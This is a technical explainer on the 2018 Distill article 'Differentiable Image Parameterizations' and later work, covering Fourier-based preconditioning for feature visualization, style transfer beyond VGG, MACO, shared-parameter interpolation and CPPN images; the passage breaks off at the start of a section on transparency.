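# Differentiable Image Parameterizations: the 2018 Distill article and its role in feature visualization

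## How an image is optimized, and why the choice of parameters matters

A differentiable image parameterization is a rule for turning a set of adjustable numbers into an image, chosen so that a computer can calculate how a small change in each number would change the image. Researchers use such rules to optimize an image, which means adjusting it step by step until it has a desired effect on a neural network. The adjustable numbers are usually the red, green and blue values of the pixels. *Differentiable Image Parameterizations*, a 2018 article by Alexander Mordvintsev, Nicola Pezzotti, Ludwig Schubert and Chris Olah in the online machine learning journal Distill, explores other choices, including spatial frequencies, the weights of a small neural network and the texture of a 3D object. Different choices can produce very different images even when the goal stays the same.

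The article is part of interpretability research, which studies what goes on inside trained neural networks. Its main application in that field is feature visualization, which means making an image that strongly activates a chosen part of a network to see what that part responds to. People also use the same methods to make art.

### Running a classifier in reverse

An image classifier gives a picture a score for each of many classes, such as "banana" or "Labrador retriever". Most of the Distill work used InceptionV1, also known as GoogLeNet, a convolutional network trained on the photo collection ImageNet. Each layer of such a network applies a set of detectors at every position of the image. The neurons that apply the same detector form a channel, and a neuron's activation measures how strongly the detector responds at that neuron's position.

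Training adjusts the network's weights while the images stay as they are. Feature visualization swaps the roles: the weights stay fixed and the image changes. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, start from random noise and choose an objective f(x), for instance the activation of one neuron or of a whole channel. They then repeat a small uphill step:

x ← x + η ∇f(x)

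Here x is the list of all pixel values, η is the step size, and the gradient ∇f(x) gives the rate at which the objective changes as each pixel value increases. Backpropagation, which is also used in training, computes this gradient by working backward from the chosen neurons through the layers to the pixels. A color image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and every step adjusts all of them.

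The objective determines what the image can show. Optimizing for a single neuron produces one pattern in one place, while optimizing for a channel tends to fill the image with copies of the pattern, because the channel has a neuron near every pixel. To visualize a class, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert preferred to optimize its raw score rather than its final probability, because the easiest way to raise the probability is often to lower the scores of other classes.

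One could also search a photo collection for the pictures that activate a neuron most, but photographs contain many things that merely occur together. Optimization helps separate what causes the activation from what accompanies it, although the network may itself have learned to associate the two. In *Inceptionism*, Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015) generated images of dumbbells from one classifier, and the dumbbells had muscular arms attached. They suggested that the network might never have been shown a dumbbell without an arm holding it.

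### Why raw pixels give noise

This method works badly when applied directly to pixels. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert obtained images full of noise and meaningless high-frequency patterns, which alternate over a pixel or two, and careful tuning of the step size did not remove them. After long optimization some of the genuine feature appeared, but the noise still dominated. These noisy images do raise the activation, which is why the three researchers saw a close relation to adversarial examples, images with small changes that make a classifier go wrong.

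Part of the cause is how networks shrink an image as it passes through them. A strided convolution moves its window two or more pixels at a time, and a pooling layer condenses each small block of values into one. When the gradient passes back through these layers, it spreads unevenly from the smaller grid to the larger one. In *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts*, Odena, Dumoulin and Olah (2016) worked out the overlap for a window three pixels wide that moves two pixels at a time. Along a line, some positions receive contributions from twice as many windows as their neighbors. In two dimensions, some receive contributions from up to four times as many.

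The gradient can have a regular pattern even when the detector covers every pixel equally. *Smooth Deep Saliency* (Herdt, Schmidt and colleagues, 2024) gives a small example with a 16 by 16 image in which every pixel equals 1. A 2 by 2 detector with three weights of 1 and one of −1 moves across it two pixels at a time, so each pixel is multiplied by exactly one weight. If the objective is the sum of the outputs, three pixels in each 2 by 2 block get a gradient of 1 and the fourth gets −1. The gradient therefore has a pattern that repeats every two pixels, although the image is uniform.

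Max pooling worsens noise and checkerboard patterns in the gradient because it keeps only the largest value in each block and sends the whole gradient back to that position. InceptionV1 uses strided max pooling, and *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) reports both artifacts in the model's gradients.

Olah and his coauthors said in 2017 that they did not fully understand the patterns, but later measurements support their suspicion about pooling and strides. In *Saliency Strikes Back* (2023), Muzellec, Fel and colleagues traced the gradient through ResNet50, a widely used classifier, and found a jump in high-frequency content at each max-pooling step. An untrained copy of the network showed a similar trend, so the effect does not depend on training. Replacing max pooling with average pooling clearly changed the trend. When they filtered the high frequencies out of the gradient,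 the remainder predicted the network's response to small image changes almost as well as the full gradient did, so much of the gradient's fine detail carries little information about the network's behavior. They were studying heatmaps that explain a classifier's decisions, so the experiment does not show how much of the noise in an optimized image comes from these high frequencies.

A cheap remedy is transformation robustness: shift, scale or rotate the image at random before each step, so that only patterns that survive small movements keep growing. The checkerboard belongs to the network's grid and stays put while the image moves, so its contributions fall on different pixels each time and partly cancel. Odena and colleagues demonstrated this with DeepDream, Google's 2015 program for amplifying patterns in pictures: a fixed position gave severe artifacts, and a different position at each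 step reduced them. The standard recipe in *Feature Visualization* has these steps:

- pad the image by 16 pixels and shift it by up to 16;
- scale it by a random factor between 0.95 and 1.05;
- rotate it by up to 5 degrees either way;
- shift it again by up to 8 pixels, then crop the padding.

Other remedies have clearer drawbacks. Penalizing differences between neighboring pixels, or blurring the image after each step, suppresses noise but also weakens real edges. Using a learned model of natural photographs gives the most realistic pictures, but makes it hard to tell which details come from the classifier and which come from the learned model.

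Some researchers had blurred the gradient instead of the image. This reduces high frequencies but still lets them build up where the gradient consistently pushes toward them. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert recognized this as a change of parameters and doubted that it was a penalty on certain images.

### Optimizing something other than pixels

Let θ stand for the numbers being adjusted and let g be the rule that turns them into an image, so that x = g(θ). The objective, seen as a function of θ, is f(g(θ)). By the chain rule its gradient is

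∇θ f(g(θ)) = Jᵀ ∇f(x)

where J, the Jacobian of g, is the table of rates at which each pixel value changes with each parameter. Backpropagation computes the product without writing the table out. It proceeds to the pixels as before and then carries on through g. The classifier needs no change, and g can be anything through which gradients can flow. Savani, Finzi and Kolter (2024), in *Diffusing Differentiable Representations*, describe later methods for generating 3D scenes that rest on the same step: an image model supplies a gradient for a rendered view, and Jᵀ carries it back to the parameters of the scene.

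The simplest case is a linear rule, x = Aθ, with a fixed matrix A. The Jacobian is then A itself, and one gradient step on θ gives

θ′ = θ + η Aᵀ ∇f(x)

Multiplying both sides by A shows what happens to the image:

x′ = Aθ′ = x + η AAᵀ ∇f(x)

An ordinary pixel step would have added η ∇f(x). With the new parameters, the gradient is multiplied by AAᵀ. Optimization textbooks call this preconditioning, which means rescaling or mixing the directions of a problem so that gradient steps make better progress. Conversely, any positive definite preconditioner P corresponds to a change of parameters, because P can be factored as AAᵀ. *Simple Linear Neuron Boosting* (2025) uses the same identity for the weights of a model.

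The effect is visible with just two neighboring pixels, described by a shared brightness s and a contrast d, with x₁ = s + 0.1d and x₂ = s − 0.1d. Let A be the matrix that maps (s, d) to (x₁, x₂). A gradient of (1, 1), which brightens both pixels, becomes (2, 2) after multiplication by AAᵀ. A gradient of (1, −1), the smallest possible checkerboard, becomes (0.02, −0.02). The checkerboard now grows a hundredth as fast as the shared brightness, although every image is still possible and the objective contains no penalty.

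If A is invertible, every image corresponds to exactly one θ and keeps the same value of f, so the optima don't change. A small enough gradient step in θ still increases f, because the first-order gain is η‖Aᵀ∇f(x)‖², which is positive unless the gradient is zero. Savani and colleagues say that multiplying the gradient by any positive semidefinite matrix doesn't change the solution of an optimization. This is slightly too broad, because a matrix that erases some directions can stop the optimization before it reaches an optimum. The matrix has to be positive definite.

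An image objective has many local optima, so the choice of parameters can affect which one the optimizer reaches. Each optimum has a basin of attraction, the set of starting points from which the optimizer ends there. Changing coordinates leaves the optima in place but changes the direction of steepest ascent, which can move the boundaries between basins. The same starting image may therefore lead to one optimum in pixel coordinates and a different one in the new coordinates.

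Preconditioning also affects speed, because a good choice of A lowers κ, the ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest. For plain gradient steps near an optimum, *Preconditioning for Accelerated Gradient Descent Optimization and Regularization* (2024) gives the convergence rate (κ − 1)/(κ + 1). With the best fixed step size, cutting the error to a tenth takes about 115 steps when κ = 100 and two or three when κ = 2.

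The derivation assumes plain gradient ascent, but *Feature Visualization* used Adam, an optimizer that adjusts each parameter's step to the recent size of its gradient. Scaling one parameter by 0.1 slows its effect on the image a hundredfold under plain ascent, but only about tenfold under Adam. The coordinates therefore still matter under Adam, though the exact factor AAᵀ no longer applies.

### Four reasons why the choice matters

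In *Differentiable Image Parameterizations*, Mordvintsev, Pezzotti, Schubert and Olah give four reasons why a new parameterization can change the result even when the objective stays the same. One is that it can make optimization easier, through the preconditioning effect just derived. Their example is style transfer, which gives one picture the visual style of another. When they optimized frequencies instead of pixels, style transfer worked on a network that had not produced appealing results before.

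"Differentiable Image Parameterizations" describes aligned interpolations, which are series of visualizations that shift gradually from one neuron to another. When the frames are optimized separately, eyes and other landmarks appear in different places. Sharing some parameters across all frames enlarges the basins of attraction in which the landmarks line up.

In practice, it is hard to tell whether a preconditioner reaches the same result faster or leads to a different basin of attraction. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert found signs of both with theirs. Ordinary gradient descent kept improving as they increased the number of steps exponentially, which suggests that it was only slow. But with all other regularizers switched off, the preconditioner still seemed to reduce high-frequency patterns.

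Unlike an invertible A, an added constraint removes images from the search. For example, a rule g might always paint the border black. The optimizer then finds the best image that g can produce, which may not be an optimum among all images, so the guarantee for an invertible A no longer holds. "Differentiable Image Parameterizations" demonstrates this with a compositional pattern producing network (CPPN), a small network that maps each position to a color.

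θ can also describe something other than a flat image, such as a 3D model, which a renderer turns into the flat image that the classifier receives. Since a single view leaves much of the object undetermined, each step uses a randomly chosen view, and the object is optimized to do well on average. The article applies this approach to textures for 3D objects, style transfer onto such textures, and semi-transparent images, where a random background replaces the random view.

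### From DeepDream to July 2018

The work grew out of DeepDream. In the June 2015 post behind that program, Mordvintsev and colleagues turned random noise into an image of a banana. They reported that this worked poorly until they required the image to have statistics like those of natural images, such as correlated neighboring pixels. The decorrelated Fourier parameterization builds these statistics into the coordinates by describing an image with scaled spatial frequencies and statistically independent color directions.

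That method dates from *Feature Visualization*, published on 7 November 2017, not from the 2018 article. According to the 2017 contribution notes, Mordvintsev had discovered in earlier work that normalizing the gradient's frequencies radically changed the images. Olah reinterpreted this as adaptive gradient descent in a different basis, and together they tried several parameterizations. According to the same notes, the section on preconditioning is probably the 2017 article's biggest technical contribution. That article also briefly covers shared parameters for interpolation.

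*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* followed on 6 March 2018. It combined feature visualization with attribution, which estimates how much each part of a network contributed to a decision, so that readers could trace the influence of a "floppy ear" detector on the score for "Labrador retriever". On the same day, Google announced Lucid, an open-source library for this kind of work, in a Google Open Source post also titled *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018). Lucid built on the DeepDream code and came with notebooks that run in a web browser without installation.

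*Differentiable Image Parameterizations*, published on 25 July 2018, turned the specific technique of 2017 into the general question of which image-making processes gradients can pass through, and presented the answers as tools for visualization and art. According to its contribution notes, Mordvintsev was responsible for the transparency, CPPN and 3D parameterizations and for style transfer on other networks. Olah developed the shared parameterization for alignment and was lightly involved in the transparency and 3D work. Pezzotti and Schubert refined the final versions and designed the interactive diagrams. Pezzotti also drafted the text, and Schubert prepared most of the notebooks from earlier code by Mordvintsev and Olah.

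Each of the six demonstrations has its own notebook built on Lucid. The library's design reflects the article's idea, since a user supplies the network, the objective and the function that produces the image separately, and can replace that function without changing the other two. The code is still available under the Apache 2.0 license, but ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects, lists the repository as archived, with the last change in February 2023.

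## Frequencies instead of pixels: clearer visualizations and style transfer beyond VGG

The decorrelated Fourier parameterization describes an image as a sum of waves. A wave's frequency is the number of cycles it completes per pixel. Low frequencies form broad areas of light and dark, and high frequencies form fine detail. The optimizer adjusts the strength and position of each wave, and a fixed calculation turns the waves into pixels. Lucid and its PyTorch version, Lucent, use this parameterization by default.

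### From waves to pixels

The GitHub user ryanholbrook (2021), in *Optimization Visualization*, adapted Lucid's code for a newer version of TensorFlow. The adapted code builds an image as follows:

1. Store a coefficient for each wave in each of three channels. Each coefficient has two parts, which together fix the wave's strength and position. The starting values are small random numbers.
2. Multiply each coefficient by one over its frequency. The constant wave has frequency zero, so the code gives it the same factor as the slowest wave.
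3. Apply the inverse Fourier transform, which adds up the waves and gives three numbers at every position.
4. Multiply those three numbers by a 3 by 3 matrix to get red, green and blue.
5. Apply the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ), which squeezes every value into the valid range between 0 and 1.

Optimization changes only the frequency coefficients. A 128 by 128 color image takes 49,920 numbers in this form, compared with 49,152 pixel values. Because the coefficients can still produce practically any image, the parameterization acts only as a preconditioner.

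### Why waves, and why one over the frequency

Neighboring pixels in photographs usually have similar values. Suppose two neighbors have the same variance σ² and a correlation of 0.9. Their sum then has variance 3.8σ² and their difference has variance 0.2σ², but the sum and the difference are uncorrelated. The Fourier transform of a two-pixel image consists of this sum and difference.

The same thing happens in larger images if the correlation between two pixels depends only on the distance and direction between them. Multiplying by the table of pixel covariances is then a convolution, which the Fourier transform turns into a separate multiplication for each frequency. *Feature Visualization* calls the resulting coefficients independent, but this argument shows only that they are uncorrelated. In real photographs they are not independent, because a sharp edge requires waves of many frequencies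 to line up at the same place.

Uncorrelated coefficients can still differ greatly in size, like the sum and the difference above. In natural photographs, a wave's typical strength is roughly inversely proportional to its frequency. If each coefficient is divided by its wave's frequency, coefficients of equal size produce waves with about the same relative strengths as in a photograph.

In an image 128 pixels wide, the slowest wave along one axis has a frequency of 1/128 and the fastest has a frequency of 1/2. Their scale factors are 128 and 2, a ratio of 64. Suppose a small increase in either wave would improve the objective equally. Under plain gradient ascent, the scale factor applies twice, so the slowest wave moves 64² = 4,096 times as far as the fastest. Under Adam, it applies roughly once, so the slowest wave moves about 64 times as far.

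Without the scaling, the Fourier transform is essentially a rotation of pixel space, so plain gradient ascent would follow almost the same path as it does with pixels. Adam would follow a different path even then, because it adjusts the step size of each coordinate separately.

### Decorrelating the colors

The Fourier transform removes correlations between positions but not between colors, so Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert measured how the colors vary together in the training images. They describe using a Cholesky decomposition, which factors the covariance matrix into a triangular matrix times its transpose. The matrix in the code that ryanholbrook adapted also removes correlations between colors, but it is not triangular, and its name suggests a singular value decomposition.

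Each column of this matrix is a direction in color space:

- The first adds 0.26, 0.27 and 0.27 to red, green and blue, so it changes the brightness.
- The second adds 0.09 to red and subtracts 0.09 from blue.
- The third subtracts 0.05 from green and adds 0.02 to red and 0.03 to blue.

The brightness direction is about 3.6 times as long as the second and 7.5 times as long as the third. Equal changes in the three coefficients therefore mostly make the image lighter or darker. Strong colors, like fine detail, are still possible but require a more persistent gradient.

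### Faster, or different?

Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert made the images in *Feature Visualization* by running Adam for 2,560 steps at a learning rate of 0.05, with the random shifts, scalings and rotations listed earlier. They thought the Fourier images looked much better and developed faster, but warned that fair comparisons are hard because the results depend on settings such as the learning rate. They therefore remained unsure whether the parameterization does more than speed up the search.

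A Lucid notebook lets readers repeat the comparison for one channel of InceptionV1. The last cell has one switch for frequencies and colors together and another for the random transformations, so they can run all four combinations. An earlier cell, meant to show the effect of the transformations, is less useful as a test because it leaves the Fourier parameterization on.

Reinbold and Westermann (2020) provide better evidence in *Inverting the Feature Visualization Process for Feedforward Neural Networks*, although their experiment had a different purpose. They tried to work out from a finished image which combination of channels the optimizer had been maximizing. Their method depends on the image being close to an optimum, where the gradient is nearly zero. On a GoogLeNet layer with 512 channels, the combination they recovered was about 10 degrees from the true one, while the layer's activations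 were about 45 degrees from it.

Reinbold and Westermann then compared pixels, unscaled Fourier coefficients and scaled ones. The images differed notably, but the recovery worked equally well. If the pixel images had been unfinished, the recovery should have been worse. The result therefore suggests that the parameterizations led to different optima, at least without random transformations and after about 3,500 steps. However, they did not set out to test this, and an image can have a small gradient while still improving slowly.

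### Style transfer and the Gram matrix

Mordvintsev, Pezzotti, Schubert and Olah also tested the parameterization on style transfer. Leon Gatys, Alexander Ecker and Matthias Bethge introduced the neural version of this technique in 2015. It optimizes an image to match the activations that a content image and a style image produce in a classifier. The optimized image should activate the same channels at the same positions as the content image, but its match to the style image should not depend on position.

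The usual measure of style is the Gram matrix, a table with one entry for each pair of channels in a layer:

Gᵢⱼ = Σₖ Fᵢₖ Fⱼₖ

Here Fᵢₖ is the activation of channel i at position k. Suppose one channel detects yellow and has activations (2, 0, 1) at three positions, while another detects swirls and has activations (2, 0, 0). Their entry in the Gram matrix is 2 × 2 = 4. If the swirl moves to the second position, where there is no yellow, the entry drops to 0. If the yellow and the swirl move together, the entry stays at 4. The matrix records that the swirls are yellow, but not where they are.

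Almost everyone used VGG as the classifier for style transfer. VGG is a large network from 2014, built as a plain stack of small convolutions and pooling layers. People had posted results from other networks online, but these were consistently poor. *Differentiable Image Parameterizations* mentions two existing explanations. One was that VGG is so large that it keeps visual information which other networks discard because it doesn't help classification. The other was that most networks shrink the image more aggressively and lose spatial detail. Mordvintsev and his coauthors suspected that the checkerboard patterns in the gradients of most modern networks were a further cause, because they could make the stylized image harder to optimize.

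The article's demonstration uses InceptionV1. In the accompanying Lucid notebook, the content image is a 512 by 512 photograph of Big Ben and the style image is Van Gogh's "Starry Night". The content activations come from one layer, mixed3b, and the Gram matrices come from five layers, from conv2d2 near the input to mixed4c in the middle of the network. The objective sums the average absolute differences in both, with a weight of 100 on content, and the optimizer runs for 512 steps.

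The notebook has three runs:

- The first uses the Fourier parameterization, decorrelated colors and random transformations, and gives a convincing style transfer.
- The second uses pixels but keeps the transformations.
- The third uses pixels without transformations.

The two pixel runs still mix the content with the style, but the results are worse, with visible checkerboard patterns, so transformations alone were not enough. The notebook has no run with the Fourier parameterization and no transformations, so it can't show whether the parameterization is enough by itself.

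The evidence for the improvement is side-by-side pictures, with no quality measurements or viewer ratings. The article shows that InceptionV1 can produce appealing style transfer, but it doesn't test the three explanations against each other.

### Why VGG worked so well

Nakano (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Neural Style Transfer*, proposed an explanation based on adversarial examples. Classifiers partly rely on patterns that predict the right class but make no sense to people. If VGG picks up fewer of these patterns, matching its activations should give images that look more correct to people. Nakano also suggested that random transformations help other networks because they weaken such patterns.

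To test the idea, Nakano compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with one trained to resist adversarial examples. Both used the same architecture and style transfer code, so only the weights differed. The robust network did far better. Its results looked close to VGG's at first glance, though slightly noisier. Nakano tried several settings for each image and picked the best output by hand, which made the comparison fairer to each network but more subjective.

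The experiment shows that robustness can help style transfer, but not that it explains why VGG works so well. Nakano noted that VGG is only slightly more robust than ResNet, and that AlexNet, an older network with a poor reputation for style transfer, is more robust than VGG. In a reply published with the comment, Andrew Ilyas and colleagues reported that AlexNet works with a few of its early layers. They also found that the network used for style matters much more than the one used for content. They measured robustness layer by layer and found that the first layers of VGG and AlexNet were almost as robust as those of the specially trained ResNet. Style transfer from a single layer also tended to work better when that layer was robust.

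Wang, Li and Vasconcelos (2021), in *Rethinking and Improving the Robustness of Image Style Transfer*, looked at the architecture instead. They started from the observation that a VGG with random weights performs comparably to a trained one, which is hard to reconcile with explanations based on what VGG learned.

They mainly suspected the residual connection, which adds a layer's input to its output. Style transfer improved drastically when they removed these connections from a randomly weighted ResNet-50, and the results became much worse when they added them to a VGG-like network. Changing the architecture directly gives stronger evidence of a cause than comparing finished networks.

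The proposed mechanism is that large activations build up from layer to layer because each block adds to values that are already positive. A few channels then dominate the Gram matrix in the deeper layers. Because the style objective squares the differences, the optimizer mostly fits those few large entries and does little to match the rest of the style.

Wang and colleagues therefore applied a softmax function to the activations before computing the objective, which evens out the peaks without changing the network. They asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk which of two images more closely resembled the style image. With a trained ResNet, the workers chose the smoothed version 83% of the time. They also preferred the smoothed ResNet to ordinary VGG, 67% to 33%. For VGG, smoothing made little difference (52% to 48%). The workers judged only style, so these figures don't measure how well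 each method preserved the content.

Residual connections explain ResNet's failure well, but not the failure that the 2018 demonstration fixed, because InceptionV1 has no residual connections. Its modules run several convolutions side by side and join the outputs, without adding the input back. Wang and colleagues tested Inception-v3, a later version, and people preferred the smoothed images by 65% to 35%. The visible improvement was smaller than for ResNet, and Wang and colleagues did not investigate why.

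VGG is also unusually easy to visualize. Olah told Nakano that feature visualization works well on VGG even without transformations or a decorrelated parameterization. A method that gives good pictures on VGG may therefore fail on other networks.

### Where the Fourier parameterization fails

The scaling slows the growth of high frequencies but doesn't prevent it. Fel, Boissin and colleagues found in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (2023) that high frequencies still build up on a vision transformer, a newer type of network that divides an image into patches and relates them to one another. They made ten Fourier visualizations for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes and averaged their frequency spectra. The visualizations had far more energy in the high frequencies than ImageNet photographs do. Fel and colleagues did not see this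 on VGG.

MACO separates each wave's strength, or magnitude, from its position, or phase. It fixes every magnitude at its average over ImageNet and optimizes only the phases, which halves the number of parameters. This choice has some support from research on human vision, which suggests that people recognize objects mainly from phase. Phase determines where waves line up to form edges, so optimizing it can still produce shapes.

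MACO constrains the optimization rather than just preconditioning it. Every wave must keep its average strength, so the optimizer can't add high-frequency energy, however strongly the gradient favors it, and can't produce a blank image or one with a single set of stripes. If a network responds to an unusual spectrum, MACO will hide this, and Fel and colleagues acknowledge that an informative visualization may need to depart from natural statistics.

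The MACO paper compared MACO with the Fourier method and with pixels, using 500 class visualizations for each network. The plausibility distance measures how far a visualization lies from real photographs of its class in the network's internal representations. FID compares the visualizations as a group with real photographs. Lower values are better for both.

| Network | Measure | MACO | Fourier | Pixels |
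|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlexiViT | Plausibility distance | 1,473 | 1,815 | 1,866 |
| FlexiViT | FID | 230.68 | 250.25 | 247.12 |
| ViT | Plausibility distance | 1,097 | 1,817 | 1,920 |
| ViT | FID | 241.68 | 257.81 | 268.59 |
| ResNetV2 | Plausibility distance | 1,248 | 1,837 | 1,933 |
| ResNetV2 | FID | 312.66 | 318.15 | 346.41 |

MACO has the best score in every row. The Fourier method is only slightly better than pixels on most measures, and slightly worse on FID for FlexiViT. Both used the same ten transformations, so switching from pixels to Fourier coordinates brought little improvement on these networks.

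Fel and colleagues also tested the images on classifiers that had not been used to make them. VGG16 recognized the intended class in 64% of the MACO images made for FlexiViT, compared with 30% of the Fourier images. For ResNetV2, the figures were 90% and 20%.

The fixed magnitudes are only part of the explanation, because MACO also uses different transformations, which add random noise and take crops that cover about a quarter of the image on average. Fel and colleagues removed these one at a time in a separate test on FlexiViT. Without them, and without a mask that hides unimportant areas, MACO had a plausibility distance of 707, against 736 for the Fourier method without its transformations, but its FID was worse, at 324.5 against 312.5. Much of MACO's advantage on these scores seems to come from combining the fixed magnitudes with the crops.

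### Do the clearer pictures help people?

Realistic images are not necessarily informative, so Fel and colleagues also ran an experiment with people. Participants saw two copies of the same photograph, each with a square covering a different part, and chose the copy they thought a network would favor for a given class. A useful visualization should help them see which part matters. One group saw Fourier visualizations, two groups saw MACO images, one with the mask and one without, and a control group saw no visualizations. Each person answered 57 questions about VGG16, ResNet50 and a vision transformer.

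The researchers analyzed the answers of 174 people, after excluding 17 who scored significantly below chance. Compared with no images, MACO images with the mask roughly doubled the odds of a correct answer, and MACO images without it multiplied the odds by about 2.5. Both versions also did significantly better than the Fourier images, which did not do significantly better than no images.

Fourier images may still be useful despite that last result. The reported differences imply that the images multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 1.3, an effect the study may have been too small to confirm. Fel and colleagues conclude that MACO helps people understand deeper models while the Fourier method does not. But their statistical model assumes that each type of image helps equally on all three networks, so it can't show that Fourier images fail on deep networks in particular.

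The task was also hard to set up. In a pilot with 42 people, participants who saw no visualizations were right 83% of the time, because the covering square often landed on the background. The researchers then moved the square onto another object or another part of the same object. All the questions were about familiar classes such as llama and broccoli, so the results may not carry over to channels inside a network, whose meaning people can't guess from a name.

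### Starting from a photograph

*Feature Accentuation* (2024) returns to the full Fourier parameterization but starts from a real photograph instead of noise. The aim is to show what a feature responds to in that particular image. The method converts the photograph x₀ into Fourier coefficients z and then maximizes

f(x) − λ‖h(x) − h(x₀)‖

where x is the image that z produces, f is the feature's activation, h gives the activations of a hidden layer and λ sets the strength of the penalty. At each step the method applies the same random crops and noise to both images. Without the penalty, the image drifts far from the photograph. A penalty on pixel differences allows only faint patterns spread across the whole image. A penalty in an early hidden layer works better and exaggerates details that are already there.

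*Feature Accentuation* compares several parameterizations and recommends the Fourier one for most uses. Its optimization starts from a photograph. MACO fixes the magnitudes to the average ImageNet spectrum, which few photographs match exactly, so it could not start from most of them without changes.

To check whether the network processes these images naturally, *Feature Accentuation* compares their activations in each layer with those of real photographs of the same class. By this measure, ordinary feature visualizations are not very similar to photographs, while the accentuated images are on average more similar to the photographs than the photographs are to one another. This is encouraging, but it may partly be because the method exaggerates typical features of a class, while real photographs also differ in background, lighting and pose.

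The method can also mislead by adding features that the network did not detect in the original photograph. When the target was a school bus and the photograph showed an iguana, for example, the optimizer added bus features. *Feature Accentuation* therefore uses an attribution-based mask that shows the changes only where the original photograph already activated the feature. The mask uses a scale set across many photographs, so it can leave an image unchanged if the feature is absent.

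## Four parameterizations that restrict the image or replace it

Parameterizing an image with frequencies and decorrelated colors changes how fast its different parts develop, but still allows practically any image. The other demonstrations in *Differentiable Image Parameterizations* make larger changes. One ties several images together, and another allows only images that a small network can produce. The rest optimize a semi-transparent picture or the surface of a 3D object.

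### Shared parameters for aligned images

To see how two channels interact, one can optimize a series of images for a weighted sum of their activations, shifting the weight from one channel to the other across the series. But images optimized separately differ in layout by chance, and these differences are much larger than those caused by the changing weights.

The remedy is to build each frame from a part of its own and a part that all frames share:

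Pᵢ = σ(Uᵢ + S)

Here Uᵢ is the unique part of frame i, S is the shared part and σ is the sigmoid function. S usually has a lower resolution, so it can determine the position of a feature such as an eye while Uᵢ adds the detail specific to each frame. The published code makes six frames of 128 by 128 pixels. It represents the unique parts with Fourier coefficients and adds coarse grids, the finest of which has half the full resolution. Most of these grids are identical for all frames, but two change gradually from the first frame to the last.

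The article explains the effect with a toy problem in which two numbers, x and y, each minimize

L(z) = (z² − 1)²

The minima are at 1 and −1, so the pair has four solutions. In two of them, x and y have the same sign, representing two frames with the same layout. The slope of the loss is 4z(z² − 1). At x = 0.5 the slope is −1.5, so gradient descent moves x up toward 1. At y = −0.1 it is 0.396, so y moves down toward −1, and the two end up unaligned.

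If x = a + s and y = b + s, where s is shared, then a step of size η raises a by 1.5η and lowers b by 0.396η. Because s receives both gradients, it rises by 1.104η. So y changes by 1.104η − 0.396η = 0.708η, which moves it toward 1. With η = 0.05, y crosses zero on the third step, and x and y then settle at 1.

This is preconditioning again. Each number now moves according to twice its own gradient plus the gradient of the other. All four solutions still exist and have the same loss, but the aligned ones have larger basins of attraction. Some starting points still lead to opposite solutions, such as x = 0.5 and y = −0.5, where the two contributions to s cancel.

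With real images, the alignment is much better but imperfect. In one run of the code, a yellow swirl in the top left corner gradually turned into an eye in the same place. The animation in the article also relies on a penalty for differences between adjacent frames, so it does not show what sharing achieves alone. If the frames share everything, they all become the same picture, whatever the weights.

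### CPPNs: an image drawn by a small network

A CPPN turns a position into a color, so applying it to every position in a grid gives an image. The optimizer adjusts the CPPN's weights.

The CPPN in the demonstration has eight layers of 24 channels, followed by an output layer for red, green and blue. Each channel passes on two numbers, the arctangent of its value and the square of that arctangent, so the next layer receives 48 inputs. The network has 8,451 weights and biases (72 in the first layer, 1,176 in each of the next seven and 147 in the output layer), while a 224 by 224 image has 150,528 pixel values.

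A CPPN has about one eighteenth as many weights as the image has color values, so it can't produce every image, and it strongly favors smooth ones. The coordinates run from about −1.73 to 1.73, so two neighboring pixels differ by only 0.016, and a smooth function usually gives them almost the same color. To produce a checkerboard, the function would have to rise or fall sharply between every pair of neighbors. The optimizer also can't change one pixel alone, because every weight affects the whole image. The code uses none of the random shifts, scalings or rotations that other feature visualizations need, so the smoothness comes from the CPPN itself.

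The output layer's weights all start at zero, so the initial image is uniform gray. Large shapes then appear before fine details. Mordvintsev and his coauthors compare the results to light paintings, which artists make by bending colored beams with prisms and mirrors, though they call the comparison fragile.

The look of the image depends heavily on the CPPN's design. Deeper networks give finer detail because each added layer can bend the pattern again. The activation function, which each layer applies to its values, also affects the shapes. Arctangents give smooth curves. ReLU, the common alternative, replaces negative values with zero, which makes the function piecewise linear before the final sigmoid, so its contours consist of straight segments. This makes the images harder to interpret, since a curve may come from the CPPN's design as much as from what the channel responds to.

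<br>

A CPPN can produce an image at any resolution because its input coordinates are continuous. One can optimize an image at 224 by 224 pixels and then evaluate the same CPPN on an 800 by 800 grid without further training. The finer grid only samples the same function more densely, so edges stay clean, as in vector graphics, but no new detail appears, although the article calls this infinite resolution.

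Blending the weights of two optimized CPPNs produces an animation of one picture morphing into the other. Unlike the frames in the aligned series above, the intermediate frames are not optimized for anything, so although they look attractive, they are not evidence about how two channels interact.

In *Fourier-CPPNs for Image Synthesis* (2019), Tesfaldet, Snelgrove and Vazquez tried to restore the missing fine detail. They kept the eight layers but replaced the three color outputs with a 10 by 10 set of frequency coefficients for each color. At each position, an inverse Fourier transform turns these coefficients into the pixel's color. Where the coefficients stay constant from pixel to pixel, the image has a repeating texture instead of a flat color.

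Tesfaldet and colleagues tested the change by reconstructing given images and measuring the error in the activations of VGG-19. The average error fell from 160,000 to 107,000, and details such as a cat's fur came out better. But outputting 300 coefficients per position instead of three colors also more than doubles the number of weights, so the larger network may explain part of the gain. The method also has a new flaw, since regions with constant coefficients show a tile that repeats every ten pixels. They did not try the method on feature visualization.

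Another option is to restrict the image to a medium, such as paint. *Neural Painters* (Nakano, 2019) optimized brushstrokes, each described by twelve numbers for its path, pressure, size and color. The painting program MyPaint is not differentiable, so Nakano first trained a network to imitate its strokes and then passed the gradients through that network. The resulting "paintings" of ImageNet classes varied widely with the number of strokes and the classifier. When one of the inputs could lift the brush off the canvas, training soon produced only invisible strokes. Small changes to these strokes made no difference to the image, so the gradient could not make them visible again.

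### Transparency: which parts of the picture matter

An ordinary visualization of a single neuron has a color at every pixel, including pixels that hardly affect the neuron, so the viewer can't tell which parts matter. This is less of a problem for a channel, whose pattern fills the whole image.

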